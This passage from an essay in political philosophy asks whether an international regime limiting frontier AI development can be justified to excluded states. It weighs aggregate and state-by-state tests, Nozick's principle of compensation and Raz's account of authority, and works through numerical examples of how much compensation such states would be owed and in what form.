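Because the excluded state shares in the added safety, only its net loss is in dispute. Of the 8 million expected deaths the regime would prevent, about 50,000 would be in a state of 50 million people. If slower growth and delayed medicines caused 80,000 extra deaths there, the state's net loss would be 30,000 lives. The regime would prevent about 265 times that many deaths elsewhere.

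The large number makes the third premise look more secure than it is. Anyone who counts gains worldwide must also count losses worldwide, and about four-fifths of humanity lives outside the United States and China. If the restrictions caused 1.6 extra deaths per 1,000 people there, as they do in this state, they would cause about 10 million deaths, and the regime would fail the aggregate test as well. The argument is much stronger if the regime cuts the risk from 10 to 2 per cent, as in the three-state example, because that would prevent about 650 million expected deaths, 4 million of them in the state of 50 million people.

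### Separate people with separate lives

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A person can sensibly accept pain today for a greater benefit next year, because that same person gets the benefit. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, where one person may get the pain and another the benefit.

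Nozick (1974) made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. We go to the dentist to avoid worse suffering later, but society is not a larger person who can make that trade-off: "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives." He therefore treated rights as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do to achieve a goal, even that of reducing the total number of rights violations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, these rights constrain institutions as well as individuals, even without a social contract. They would therefore constrain the officials of an AI regime.

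A reply in *Reading Nozick* (1981), a collection of essays on the book, is that weighing people's interests against each other doesn't require a "social entity", only the common belief that, for example, it is worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one person to suffer a similar one.

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) rejected even that belief. He imagined having a drug that could save either five strangers, who each need a fifth of it, or one man, David, who needs it all. If someone told David that five deaths would be worse than his, David could ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would suffer five times that loss. With no special tie to any of them, Taurek would flip a coin, even if one side had fifty people. On this view, the 8 million expected deaths give no more reason to act than a single death would.

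Few people would flip that coin, and Taurek's case differs from an AI regime. The drug saves either David or the five, whereas the regime makes everyone safer, including the excluded state's people. In a footnote, Taurek set aside cases where the groups overlap and admitted that it isn't obvious how his view applies to them.

Taurek's argument also assumes that a third party has the same duty as the person who would bear the loss. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit 1978) examines this assumption using a choice between saving one stranger's arm and another stranger's life. Taurek reasoned that because the first stranger may save his own arm, we may save it too, and so need not save the life. Parfit asked whether some difference between us and the first stranger could give us a duty he lacks. One obvious difference is that he would be giving up his own arm. Similarly, the mid-sized state's government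 has special duties to its citizens and may be entitled to put them first. An impartial body that drafts or judges a treaty has no special duties of this kind, so the treaty could be justified even if the state is right to object.

### Comparing objections one at a time

T. M. Scanlon offered a way to take each person seriously without Taurek's coin toss. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To decide whether a rejection is reasonable, we compare the objections that individuals could make on their own behalf, one against one, so a million people cannot combine their small objections into a large one.

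This seems to favour the excluded state, but it need not. Treat each state in the three-state example as one person. The mid-sized state's objection to the regime is its net loss of 6.7. The adopter's objection to the race is that it would lose the 8 that the regime would give it. The adopter's objection is larger, so a one-against-one comparison favours the regime, although the regime fails the party-by-party test. The mid-sized state would have the larger objection only if the restrictions cost it more than 16 before counting its added safety, instead of 14.7. (Scanlon's test also admits objections about unfair treatment, which the mid-sized state could add to its loss.)

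Refusing to add up different people's gains is therefore not enough to support the party-by-party test. Supporters of the test must also claim that taking something from a state is worse than failing to give another state something of equal or slightly greater value. Nozick's constraints would supply that claim, because they forbid certain ways of treating people but don't require anyone to provide benefits.

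It isn't clear that the race respects those constraints any better than the regime does. States that build dangerous systems in a race impose a risk of death on people who never agreed to it. Nozick also wrote that a ban on aggression does not forbid using force in defence against someone who endangers others through no fault of their own. A state with a serious frontier programme might be such a threat, but one with no prospect of reaching the frontier would not be, so a restriction that left it worse off would need another justification.

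Nozick hoped to avoid deciding whether the constraints may be broken to avert "catastrophic moral horror". Human extinction is the clearest example. Someone who accepts his view could still hold that the regime may override an excluded state's rights if it cuts the risk of extinction by 8 percentage points, but not if it cuts it by only 0.1.

### Whether states are separate in the same way

A person has only one life, and nothing that happens to other people makes up for losing it. A state's loss, by contrast, is already a sum of many people's gains and losses, so a net loss of 6.7 could mean that everyone loses a little or that a few lose a great deal.

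Nozick thought the case for non-aggression was, if anything, stronger between individuals than between nations, because nations contain individuals whom others might legitimately protect.

The separateness of persons is therefore an awkward basis for the party-by-party test. Almost every regime fails the test if it applies to each person, but applying it to each state lets a government offset one citizen's loss with another's gain, which is what Rawls and Nozick objected to.

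Rawls did treat losses between states differently from losses within one. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that no people would accept, as a basic principle, that another people's gains could outweigh its own hardships. The lack of a world government to tax the winners and support the losers is a good reason for this distinction, but it is also a reason to set up payments to the losers. Once those payments exist, the lack of a world government is no longer a reason to reject the regime.

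### Limited aggregation

Many people find both extremes hard to accept. They think we should save a million people from a serious injury rather than one person from death, but they would not let someone die to spare any number of people a headache. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defended a principle that gives both answers, which he called "Aggregate Relevant Claims". Its rules are roughly these:

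1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim.
5. We should satisfy the largest total of the claims that count, weighted by strength.

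In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) decides which claims are strong enough to count against a stronger one by asking what a person could permissibly choose when only one of two people can be helped. Suppose someone could use his own medicine to save either himself from paraplegia or a stranger from death. He may save himself, so his claim counts against a life, and enough claims like his can outweigh a life. He may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so claims about headaches don't count against a life, however many there are.

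In a survey that Voorhoeve reports, 64 per cent of 532 respondents agreed with both answers, and about 31 per cent would have saved the one life in either case. Most respondents were philosophy students in London or members of a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve suspects that people interested in the problem were overrepresented. The survey therefore shows that the view appeals to people outside a small group of specialists, but not how common it is among the public. Mann (2026) defends a view of the same type, the Relevance View, against prominent objections.

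This principle can favour the leading states more than simply adding up gains and losses does. Nobody may let a stranger die to keep 2 per cent of their income. If the restrictions only made people in excluded states slightly poorer, their claims would not count against the lives that the regime saves, even if there were billions of such people. Nor would a loss of national prestige. But a person might well be allowed to refuse to live under foreign domination even to save a stranger's life, so a severe loss of independence could count.

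But slower growth also kills people in poor countries. Families with less money eat worse and reach a clinic later, and governments buy fewer vaccines. Someone who would die because of a delay in AI has as strong a claim to be saved as someone who would die in a catastrophe, so the number of people in each group matters.

About 60 million people die each year. If frontier AI would lead to medicines that prevented 1 per cent of those deaths, a regime that delayed the medicines by 14 years would result in about 8 million more deaths, which is as many lives as a 0.1-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would save in expectation. If the medicines would prevent 10 per cent of deaths, a delay of less than a year and a half would offset the same cut in risk. But if the regime cut extinction risk from 10 to 2 per cent, even medicines that effective would have to be delayed by more than a century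 to offset the benefit. These figures don't account for the ages of those who die. They also assume that the regime blocks medical research, which it could partly avoid by exempting specialised medical systems. A large reduction in risk can therefore justify a considerable delay, though a small one might not justify any.

Voorhoeve limited his argument to decisions under certainty about naturally occurring harms, but an AI regime imposes some of the harms itself and changes everyone's chances. Suppose we shrink each claim in proportion to its probability. Each person alive then has a claim to a 0.1-percentage-point lower risk of death, and nobody may let a stranger die to gain that. If we set these claims against that of a patient whom the delay would certainly kill, none of the 8 billion would count. One patient could then stop a regime that saves 8 million people on average, which is hard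 to believe. The comparison is also uneven because it treats the patient's death as certain, when nobody knows which patients will need which drugs when states sign the treaty. In the state of 50 million, the delay adds 0.16 points to each person's risk of death and the regime removes 0.1. Those risks are close enough for all the claims to count, so Voorhoeve's principle then gives the same answer as simply adding them up.

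### How the verdict can depend on the package

Limited aggregation has a more technical problem. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* discusses Joe Horton's objection that every version of the view has one of two odd results. In the first, a losing group can start to win after both groups gain claims, even though its new claims are fewer and weaker than its rival's. In the second, two groups that each lose to a rival can win when we combine them, even though we also combine their rivals.

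To see the second result, suppose that a claim counts only if it is at least half as strong as the strongest claim against it. One proposal would satisfy two claims of strength 10 at the expense of one claim of 10, so it wins 20 to 10. Another would satisfy a hundred claims of strength 4 at the expense of five claims of 7. Since 4 is more than half of 7, all the claims count and the proposal wins 400 to 35. If we combine the proposals, the claims of 4 face a claim of 10 and no longer count, because 4 is less than half of 10. The package loses 45 to 20.

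An AI treaty that capped large models and banned new open-weight models could therefore be wrong as a whole even if each half were right on its own. Hart argues that the objection is neither fatal nor a real dilemma. Anyone using the principle to judge a treaty would still have to decide whether to judge its provisions together or separately, and governments could choose whichever gave the answer they wanted.

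### A veto for tyrannies

Supporters of the aggregate test can also object that it is dangerous to let one state's loss defeat a regime. Buchanan and Keohane raise a similar worry about consent. Requiring every state's consent might seem to protect weak states from strong ones, but it would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies", and they consider that price too high. They add that weak states are in the majority in multilateral institutions, and generally have less to fear from powerful states inside them than from the same states acting outside them. (An agreement between Washington and Beijing might give weak states no votes at all, so this second point is less reassuring for AI.)

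Lefkowitz (2016) likewise argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international institutions can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement.

These arguments are much stronger against requiring every state's consent than against requiring that every state benefit. A tyrant can refuse consent whenever it suits him, but he cannot make his people worse off under the regime by claiming that they are. In the earlier example of an autocracy, the regime would pass a test based on the people's interests even if the rulers objected. Buchanan and Keohane dismiss the consent of illegitimate governments because such governments have no legitimacy to pass on. That is a reason to doubt that a dictator speaks for his people, but not a reason to ignore what happens to them.

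Part of the objection still holds. A regime that saved hundreds of millions of lives in other states would fail a strict party-by-party test if the people of one state, whether a tyranny or a democracy, really did lose a little.

Supporters of the test can reply that it entitles a state to compensation without letting it block the regime. When a government takes a field for a railway, the owner is usually entitled to a fair price but can't stop the railway by refusing to sell. In the three-state example, the leading state could satisfy the test by paying 6.7, whether or not the mid-sized state's government approved. A rule requiring its consent would let that government demand almost 80.

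For this reply to work, neither side can set the price. If the excluded state set it, that state could block the regime by making an impossible demand. Payment must also be able to repair the loss. If a state lost its independence or thousands of its people, no payment might be enough, and a strict test would then block the regime. Supporters of the test would have to accept that result or allow exceptions when the stakes are very high.

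### Where compensation does not end the dispute

If value can move freely between states, the two sides have little to disagree about in the three-state example, because a payment from the leading state can satisfy the party-by-party test without lowering the total. People who care only about the total have no reason to oppose the payment, and those who give extra weight to worse-off states have reason to support it.

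Wasteful payments create a smaller disagreement. If the leading state had to spend 20 for the mid-sized state to receive 6.7, the total would fall by 13.3. Supporters of the aggregate test would rather skip the payment, while supporters of the party-by-party test would insist on it. Both would still prefer the regime with the payment to the race.

If the leading state refuses to pay, the two sides disagree about whether to prefer the regime to the race. The regime without payment still has a higher total than the race, so those who require only a gain to humanity would accept it, and those who require every state to benefit would not. Buchanan and Keohane's allowance for grim alternatives could offer a compromise only if those in charge are willing to correct the fault. A leading state that gained 80 and would not part with 6.7 is unlikely to meet that condition. The allowance fits better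 when a state has agreed to pay but the danger is too urgent to wait for the payment.

The hardest cases are those in which the people who gain lack the money to compensate the losers. Suppose that the regime is the complete halt described earlier, under which the leading state loses 67 and the mid-sized state loses 6.7, and that each of 20 adopters gains 8 in added safety. The adopters gain 160 in total, against losses of 73.7, so in principle they could compensate both losers. Each would have to give up about 3.7, or nearly 4 per cent of everything its people value. A poor country might not be able to raise that much from taxes, because its gain is in safety, which the government cannot spend.

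Future people are in a similar position. A regime might cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points but make every existing state lose half a per cent of its value. If the risk in the race is 10 per cent, the added safety offsets a loss of only about 0.1 per cent, so every existing state would be worse off. Someone who also counts future generations could still think the regime well worth the loss. But no existing state would have a gain from which to compensate the others. Unless today's governments could borrow against the future, as John Broome suggested for climate change, the two sides would disagree even if everyone were willing to pay compensation.

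## Whether those who restrict others owe them compensation

An excluded state might be entitled to compensation even if it has no right to block the regime. But showing that the regime leaves the state worse off than an AI race would doesn't explain why the leading states should have to make up the difference. Proposals for AI treaties often treat payment as an inducement to join rather than as compensation. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), distributing AI resources and technology could encourage states that are not at the forefront of AI to take part, though it also matters for other reasons. If payment is only an inducement, a state that would join anyway because staying out is even worse gets nothing for its loss.

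In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that people who forbid others to do something risky, to make themselves safer, must compensate those the ban disadvantages. He called this the principle of compensation. It applies whether or not anyone needs the disadvantaged parties' signatures.

### The epileptic who may not drive

Nozick's main example is an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. The man might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and nobody can tell in advance which epileptics would cause accidents. Nozick asks why he should "bear the full burden of our inability". Where most people depend on cars, the ban costs him money for taxis or a chauffeur, so those who gain safety from it should compensate him.

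Nozick did not want everyone who loses from a safety rule to have a claim to compensation. If you stop somebody from playing Russian roulette on you, you owe him nothing. People who live near a factory don't have to compensate its owner for forbidding an efficient but very dangerous process. Nozick first tried to separate these cases from that of an epileptic forbidden to drive by limiting the principle to important activities that almost everyone does. But almost any act fits some ordinary description. Russian roulette can be described as a dangerous way of having fun, and the factory owner's process as a dangerous way of earning a living.

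He therefore relied on the idea of a disadvantage. In his sense, a ban disadvantages someone if it leaves them badly placed compared with the normal situation, which is different from leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A person who loses his only way of earning a living is disadvantaged, but a manufacturer who must give up his most profitable process and has other profitable ones is not. By the same reasoning, an epileptic banned from driving could claim his taxi fares but not the fortune he would have made as a racing driver.

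Nozick defined full compensation as whatever makes a person no worse off than he would otherwise have been. The party-by-party test requires full compensation if the alternative is the race. The principle of compensation usually requires less, because it covers only the disadvantage. Nozick admitted that he had not worked out the principle's details and was "not completely comfortable" using it.

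### Three excluded states

The table uses the same risks as before and compares the mid-sized state, which has a real frontier programme, with a state that only wanted the option of starting one and a state that started one to be paid to stop. The payments are averages that allow for the 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe.

| Excluded state | Value without catastrophe, race | Value without catastrophe, regime | Change in expected value | Owed under the party-by-party test | Owed under Nozick's principle |
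|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real programme | 100 | 85 | −6.7 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Option only | 100 | 99 | +7 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Programme started to be bought off | 100 | 100 | +8 | Nothing | Nothing |

The figure of 4.9 depends on how much of the mid-sized state's loss counts as a disadvantage. Very few states have a frontier programme, so losing the profits and prestige of one is like losing the most profitable process in the factory. But most states can buy AI services from competing suppliers and use them to protect their networks. Suppose 5 of the 15 points the state loses come from worse access to these ordinary benefits. Nozick's principle requires the leading state to make up for those 5 points, or 4.9 on average. The mid-sized state would still be 1.8 points worse off than in the race, so the regime would satisfy Nozick's principle but fail the party-by-party test.

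Nozick's principle can also require more than the party-by-party test does. If another state lost only those 5 points, its added safety would leave it 3.1 better off than in the race, and the test would require no payment. But the principle, as Nozick states it, makes no deduction for added safety. Other states get the same safety, so it doesn't make up for this state's disadvantage relative to them. The leading state would still owe it the 5 points.

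Whether a country is disadvantaged depends on what counts as normal. If the regime made nearly every country dependent on the same two suppliers, that dependence would become normal, and no country could claim a disadvantage. An assessor would have to compare each country's situation with what was normal before the ban.

The state that only wanted the option of building a programme has no laboratory to close. If it had one chance in 15 of building a programme worth 15, the option was worth 1 on average, much less than the added safety. The party-by-party test would require a payment only if the option were worth more than about 8, as it might be to a government that saw it as insurance against a supplier one day cutting the country off. Nozick's principle would require nothing for the option itself, since most states never had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier. Similarly, an epileptic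 barred from driving would be owed little for taxis if he lived above his shop and had never meant to buy a car.

### The programme built to be bought off

The last state in the table builds a laboratory it doesn't want because it expects the leading states to pay it to close the laboratory. Nozick discusses a similar case, in which your neighbour plans to put up an ugly building. If he really wants the building, paying him to give it up is an ordinary, productive exchange. If he invented the plan only to sell his promise to abandon it, the exchange is unproductive. You gain nothing you wouldn't have had if he had left you alone, and he would never have made the plan if everyone knew such payments were impossible. In Nozick's view, a seller of this kind may charge only for what he gives up, which here is nothing.

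The party-by-party test gives the same answer because it compares the regime with the race. Without a regime, nobody would have paid the state to stop, so it would not have built the laboratory. Like the adopter, it would have had 90 in the race and 98 under the regime. An assessor who measured losses from the day before the treaty would wrongly count the laboratory as a loss. The state also couldn't reclaim the cost of building it, at least on Nozick's account of compensation, which assumes that the person affected takes reasonable precautions to limit the loss.

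Blackmail is also unproductive in Nozick's sense. Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, mentions the suggestion that this may explain why many people think it should be illegal. The economist Murray Rothbard disagreed, describing blackmail as a sale of silence that involves no violence. Someone who accepts Rothbard's view can still reject the state's claim, because a frontier system might put people in physical danger, while revealing a secret need not. The state's offer is closer to a protection racket, where the seller threatens to do something that moral constraints already forbid.

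States may also have mixed motives. Nozick imagines a writer whose research uncovers damaging information about someone. The writer may charge for leaving it out of the book, but only as much as the lost royalties, not the highest price the subject would pay. Similarly, the mid-sized state could claim compensation for losing its programme, but not the almost 80 it might get by holding out. Nozick sees no reason why one side of an ordinary trade should get the whole gain, but he thinks that someone who merely stops endangering others needs no share of the gain. On this view, the mid-sized state would have no claim to any of the 81.3 that the regime adds to the total.

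Real programmes would be hard to tell from sham ones. The leading states could announce that they would pay nothing for programmes begun after a certain date, and see which ones continued, but this would be unfair to governments that started late for good reasons. Without a cut-off date, though, compensation would reward states for starting programmes. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, finds a similar problem in Nozick's theory. There, a protection agency offers cheap services to people it has forbidden to enforce their own rights, so people would have a reason to hold out for the lower price.

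### Whether the state had a right to what it lost

Some people would say that the leading states owe nothing even for stopping a real programme, because nobody is entitled to endanger the world. This argument is most convincing if the danger is very large. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that states signing such an agreement would treat the risk as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s, and would expect unrestricted AI development to bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth. If both assumptions are right, an excluded state would give up a great deal, but on this view it would be owed no more compensation than a factory owner who had to stop a very profitable and very dangerous process.

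Nozick's exclusions seem to support this objection. He was willing to consider compensating someone whose only possible enjoyment was playing Russian roulette on another person with a 100,000-chamber gun, though he called the supposition extravagant. A programme that raised the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be like a 1,000-chamber gun pointed at everyone at once.

Nozick also discussed a general objection to requiring compensation. If you have a right to forbid an activity, you needn't pay the people you stop, and if you have no such right, you should stop interfering. He replied that you may have a right to forbid the activity, but only on the condition that you compensate them.

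Some of Nozick's fellow libertarians also rejected forbidding an activity and then compensating those affected, but because they thought the ban itself was wrong. Warren quotes Randy Barnett's view that compensation cannot justify violating a right, and Rothbard's warning that once people may use force against merely "risky" activities, there is virtually no limit to what they may do. Warren distinguishes an armed robber entering a house from a group of known robbers meeting for pizza. The robber has begun an attack, while the meeting only makes one more likely. Training an AI system may look more like the meeting, in which case, on this view, nobody may forbid it, even with compensation. But a householder can wait until a robber arrives, whereas waiting for proof that an AI system is dangerous might leave no time to act. Nozick's conditional right suits this situation better, because any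 one programme may well be harmless, but nobody could repair the damage if it caused a catastrophe.

Even if the objection is right about dangerous programmes, it doesn't cover everything a restrictive regime might take away. A limit on the size of models would stop some harmless ones, and controls on advanced chips might leave hospitals without computing power. Losing these could leave a state worse off than it would have been in the race, even if its government never had a right to build frontier AI.

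The objection also changes what the party-by-party test measures. The test compares the regime with the race as it would actually go, so it counts gains that states would make by endangering others. An assessor could exclude gains to which a state has no right, but would then have to exclude such gains by the leading states too.

### Leading states that exempt themselves

If nobody is entitled to endanger the world, then the United States and China are not entitled to do so either. In the three-state example, the leading state gives up nothing, and its own systems might cause much of the risk that remains under the regime. An excluded state could reasonably ask why it must close its laboratory under this principle while more advanced laboratories stay open.

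Nozick considered a similar problem among people who live without a government and punish wrongdoers by unreliable methods. Each may pose little danger alone, but together they could put everyone at risk. He thought others could band together and forbid the whole set of activities, but denied that anyone was "entitled to pick who in the totality will be allowed to continue". The punishers might decide this among themselves, for example by drawing lots for a limited number of rights to continue, which they might then be able to sell. He also saw that each of them would do better to stay out of the arrangement and let the others cut back.

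Leading states that chose themselves to develop frontier AI would be doing what Nozick ruled out. They might reply that frontier AI is safer in their hands, because their laboratories are more secure and inspectors can watch two countries more easily than twenty. This reply fits the epileptic's case, in which others may keep driving because his driving is more dangerous than theirs. But it would need evidence, and it would justify only the ban. The restricted states would still be owed compensation, as the epileptic is still owed his taxi fares. If the mid-sized state's laboratory were equally safe, the state would be more like a good driver kept off a crowded road by other drivers. It could then ask for an equal chance of a licence, or a share of what the licences are worth.

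A self-chosen monopoly could also fail to prevent a race. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a national project raises questions of legitimacy because one country would make decisions that could affect all of humanity. Other states might respond by racing, which could lead to shortcuts on safety, or by threatening conflict. A joint project by several democratically accountable governments would raise fewer of these concerns. With China in the regime, its leading states could only partly fit that description.

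The leading states' recklessness would not make a third programme safe, however. The adopter's people can object to every state that puts them at risk, including the mid-sized one. The leading states' exemption therefore doesn't give the mid-sized state a right to continue, but it makes it hard for the leading states to refuse compensation on the ground that nobody had a right to build such systems. The complaint about exemption would lose most of its force under a complete halt that also bound the leading states.

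### Raz's test of authority

Nozick's principle concerns what people owe after they restrict others, while the philosopher Joseph Raz asked when someone has the authority to issue the restriction. Under his normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate over a subject if the subject would conform better to the reasons that apply to it by following the authority's directives. Raz later added that conforming to reason on the matter must be better than deciding for oneself.

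The thesis applies separately to each subject and each area. Scherz's *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!* gives the example of an expert pharmacologist who might not be bound by the state's drug safety rules because she would judge the drugs better herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*, an institution might similarly have authority over the use of force but not over trade, or over some states but not others. Poorer states might argue that environmental or trade rules don't bind them because the burdens are too heavy.

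This resembles the party-by-party test, but it doesn't require every state to gain. A state's reasons include both its own interests and its duties to people outside its borders. Scherz explains that a state acts for its citizens, whose duties to respect foreigners don't disappear when they act through a government. Following a regime's rules can therefore help a state do what it ought to do, even when it loses by doing so.

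Suppose the mid-sized state could openly ignore the ban and keep its whole programme, but doing so would raise the risk of catastrophe under the regime from 2 to 4 per cent. Its expected value would rise by 12.7, from 83.3 to 96, while the leading state would lose 20 and the adopter 2. If the mid-sized state ought to give others' interests at least 60 per cent of the weight it gives its own, it has more reason to comply than to ignore the ban. The regime can then have authority over it, even though it is 6.7 worse off under the regime than in the race. If its programme would raise the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it would have to give others' interests about 13 times the weight of its own to have more reason to comply, and the regime would probably have no authority over it on this matter.

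This calculation compares following the regime with ignoring it. It doesn't compare the regime with the race, so we can't use Raz's thesis to determine whether the regime has comparative benefit. The thesis also makes the regime's authority depend on how well the regime works. If other states were cheating and the risk was already 9 per cent, the mid-sized state would have less safety to protect by complying.

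### Tasioulas and the question of who may decide

The legal philosopher John Tasioulas applied Raz's thesis to international law. He accepted that the law's authority can vary between areas and between states, but rejected the claim that the United States is exempt from international law. According to Scherz, he argued that states have "reasons to respect and promote the collective self-determination" of other peoples, and that it is hard to see how they could do so without legal rules that bind every state. His argument counts against leading states exempting themselves from the AI rules they make for everyone else. It also gives those states a reason to care about the independence that an excluded state might lose.

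Scherz concludes more firmly that an institution must have authority over all of its members or none, because none of them can rely on it if it binds only some. An AI regime that exempted every state with a careful laboratory would encourage every government to claim that its laboratory was careful.

The main criticism of Raz's thesis is that giving good directions doesn't give anyone the right to command. Scherz uses Leslie Green's example of Carol, an excellent investment adviser. David would do best to follow her advice, but she has no authority over his money unless he grants it. Scherz concludes that an authority can't rest only on how well it serves its subjects' own interests. The leading states would therefore have to base any claim to authority over the mid-sized state on the danger its national AI programme would pose to others, not on the ground that the programme would waste its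 money.

Even that danger would not show that these particular states should decide. The mid-sized state might have a duty to keep AI safe but no duty to obey rules written in Washington and Beijing. Scherz agrees with the philosopher Thomas Christiano that where states must pursue some aim, such as peace, but can reasonably disagree about how, their consent still matters. A state that refuses to join must show how else it will contribute. The mid-sized state might, for example, propose a different treaty or open its laboratory to inspectors.

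Critics also call the thesis empty because it doesn't specify which reasons states have. Under it, a regime has authority over few of the states that lose by complying if governments should serve only their own citizens, but over many more if governments should weigh everyone's interests equally.

Compensation can narrow this disagreement. If the leading state paid the mid-sized state 6.8 for complying, the mid-sized state would gain only about 6 by ignoring the ban, instead of 12.7. It would then have more reason to comply if it gave others' interests at least about 40 per cent of the weight it gives its own, compared with nearly 60 per cent without the payment.

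## How much compensation would close the gap, and in what form

Under the party-by-party test, a state that gives up a real frontier programme is entitled to enough compensation to leave it as well off as it would be in the AI race, even if Nozick's principle would give it less. The amount depends on how much the state loses from the restrictions and how much safety it gains.

### The size of the payment

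Let t be a payment that the state receives under the regime if no catastrophe happens, measured in the same units as everything else its people value. Its expected value is then (1 − q) × (V-regime + t), compared with (1 − p) × V-race in the race. If we set these equal and solve for t, we get

t = V-race × (1 − p) / (1 − q) − V-regime.

The first term is what the state would need under the regime, if no catastrophe happened, to do as well as in the race. For the mid-sized state this is 100 × 0.90 / 0.98, or about 91.8. The restrictions leave it with 85, so t is about 6.8. For the adopter the formula gives −8.2, which means that it gains without payment and the test requires none.

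The founders can also reduce the gap by narrowing the restrictions, since each point of value this preserves for a state reduces the payment it needs, t, by a point. If the leading states exempted small models, medical systems and AI for cyber defence, and this raised the mid-sized state's value from 85 to 90, the payment would fall from 6.8 to 1.8. Exemptions also avoid the value that can be lost in transferring payments. The founders should therefore narrow the restrictions as far as they safely can before working out what they owe.

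Suppose that income stood for everything people value and that the mid-sized state earned 1 trillion dollars a year. It would then need about 68 billion dollars a year for as long as the loss lasted. The leading state's income would be ten times as large, so this would take about 0.7 per cent of it. That matches the UN's target for foreign aid, which Clare and colleagues report only 5 of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, exceeded in 2023. Compensating ten such states would take nearly 7 per cent. These figures assume a large loss of 15 points. A state that lost 9 points would need only about 8 billion dollars a year, or 0.8 per cent of its own income.

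### When no payment can close the gap

Suppose inspectors miss many secret projects, so the regime cuts the risk only from 10 to 8 per cent. The leading state gains 20 and the adopter gains 2, while the mid-sized state loses 11.8. The total still rises by 10.2, so the regime passes the aggregate test. If value can move freely between states, the leading state can cover the whole loss and keep 8.2.

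But if half of every transfer is wasted, the other two states would have to give up 23.6 to deliver 11.8, and they have gained only 22. Even if they gave up all 22, the mid-sized state would receive 11 and end up with 89.2, still less than the 90 it gets in the race, and the other two would be back where they were in the race.

In the earlier disputes, the two tests gave different results because the leading state refused to pay or the states that gained had no cash. Here those states are willing and able to pay, but they still cannot make the regime pass both tests. Supporters of the aggregate test would adopt the regime and pay little or nothing. Supporters of the party-by-party test would reject it until the founders made it safer, eased the restrictions or found a less wasteful way to pay.

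The table shows how quickly the problem grows as the regime gets weaker. The risk in the race is 10 per cent throughout.

| Chance of catastrophe under the regime | Mid-sized state's average loss | Payment it needs if no catastrophe happens | Combined gain of the other two states | Share of each transfer that must arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 110 | 4.5% |
| 2% | 6.7 | 6.8 | 88 | 7.6% |
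| 5% | 9.3 | 9.7 | 55 | 17% |
| 8% | 11.8 | 12.8 | 22 | 54% |
| 9% | 12.7 | 13.9 | 11 | Impossible |

A weak regime gives every state less safety, so the excluded state needs more compensation and the others have less reason to pay it. At 9 per cent the losses exceed the gains, so no payment could be enough.

### Matching the payment to the loss

The value lost in a transfer depends on what the leading states send. Clare and colleagues distinguish three ways to share the benefits of AI. Leading states could share the resources that developers need, such as computing power, data, skilled people and information about training methods. They could also give other states access to finished AI systems, or part of the financial proceeds. Each is suited to compensating for some of the losses a restrictive regime can cause.

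| What the excluded state loses | What could repair it | What limits the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Profits, tax revenue and jobs from its own AI industry | Money, or shares in the leading developers | The payer may stop, and the government may not pass the money on |
| Exports of chips and other hardware | Money, or guaranteed orders | A cap may reduce the demand for hardware everywhere |
| Cheap access to advanced AI | Access to the leading states' systems at an agreed price | Many people lack reliable internet, and the supplier can end the service |
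| New open-weight models | Continued release of smaller or older models, and computing power to adapt them | Nobody can recall a model after its release |
| Security against other states' AI | Shared defensive systems | The supplier may itself be the threat |
| Bargaining power, independence and standing | A share in decisions | No sum of money may be enough |

Money is the most flexible of the three because the recipient can spend it on AI or on anything else. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Clare and colleagues discuss, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold. Companies might agree while such profits seemed remote, but shareholders would have strong reasons to resist paying later. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning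 to drop the arrangement to attract investors.

Governments are reluctant for similar reasons. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a bet on the American stock market is now largely a bet on AI, so no US government would want to stop companies from profiting from AI.

Access to AI systems would be the natural remedy for higher prices or worse service. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost 20 dollars a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Clare and colleagues also estimate that moderate use of an advanced model through its developer's online service cost about 18 dollars a month, or 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as some software and streaming firms do, but customers elsewhere could disguise their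 location to get the lower price. Many people would gain little from any discount, because only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

Sharing AI resources could help a state keep some expertise and build systems in its own languages. Several governments might pool computing power for researchers to use, much as European states share the physics laboratory CERN. But computing power is of little use without data and engineers. In 2022, according to one report, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. A gift of computing power would therefore be most useful to a country with many engineers and few chips.

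Clare and colleagues identify five general difficulties with benefit sharing: it may be redundant, it may be intractable, it may raise risks, geopolitics may limit it, and leading states may use it to coerce others.

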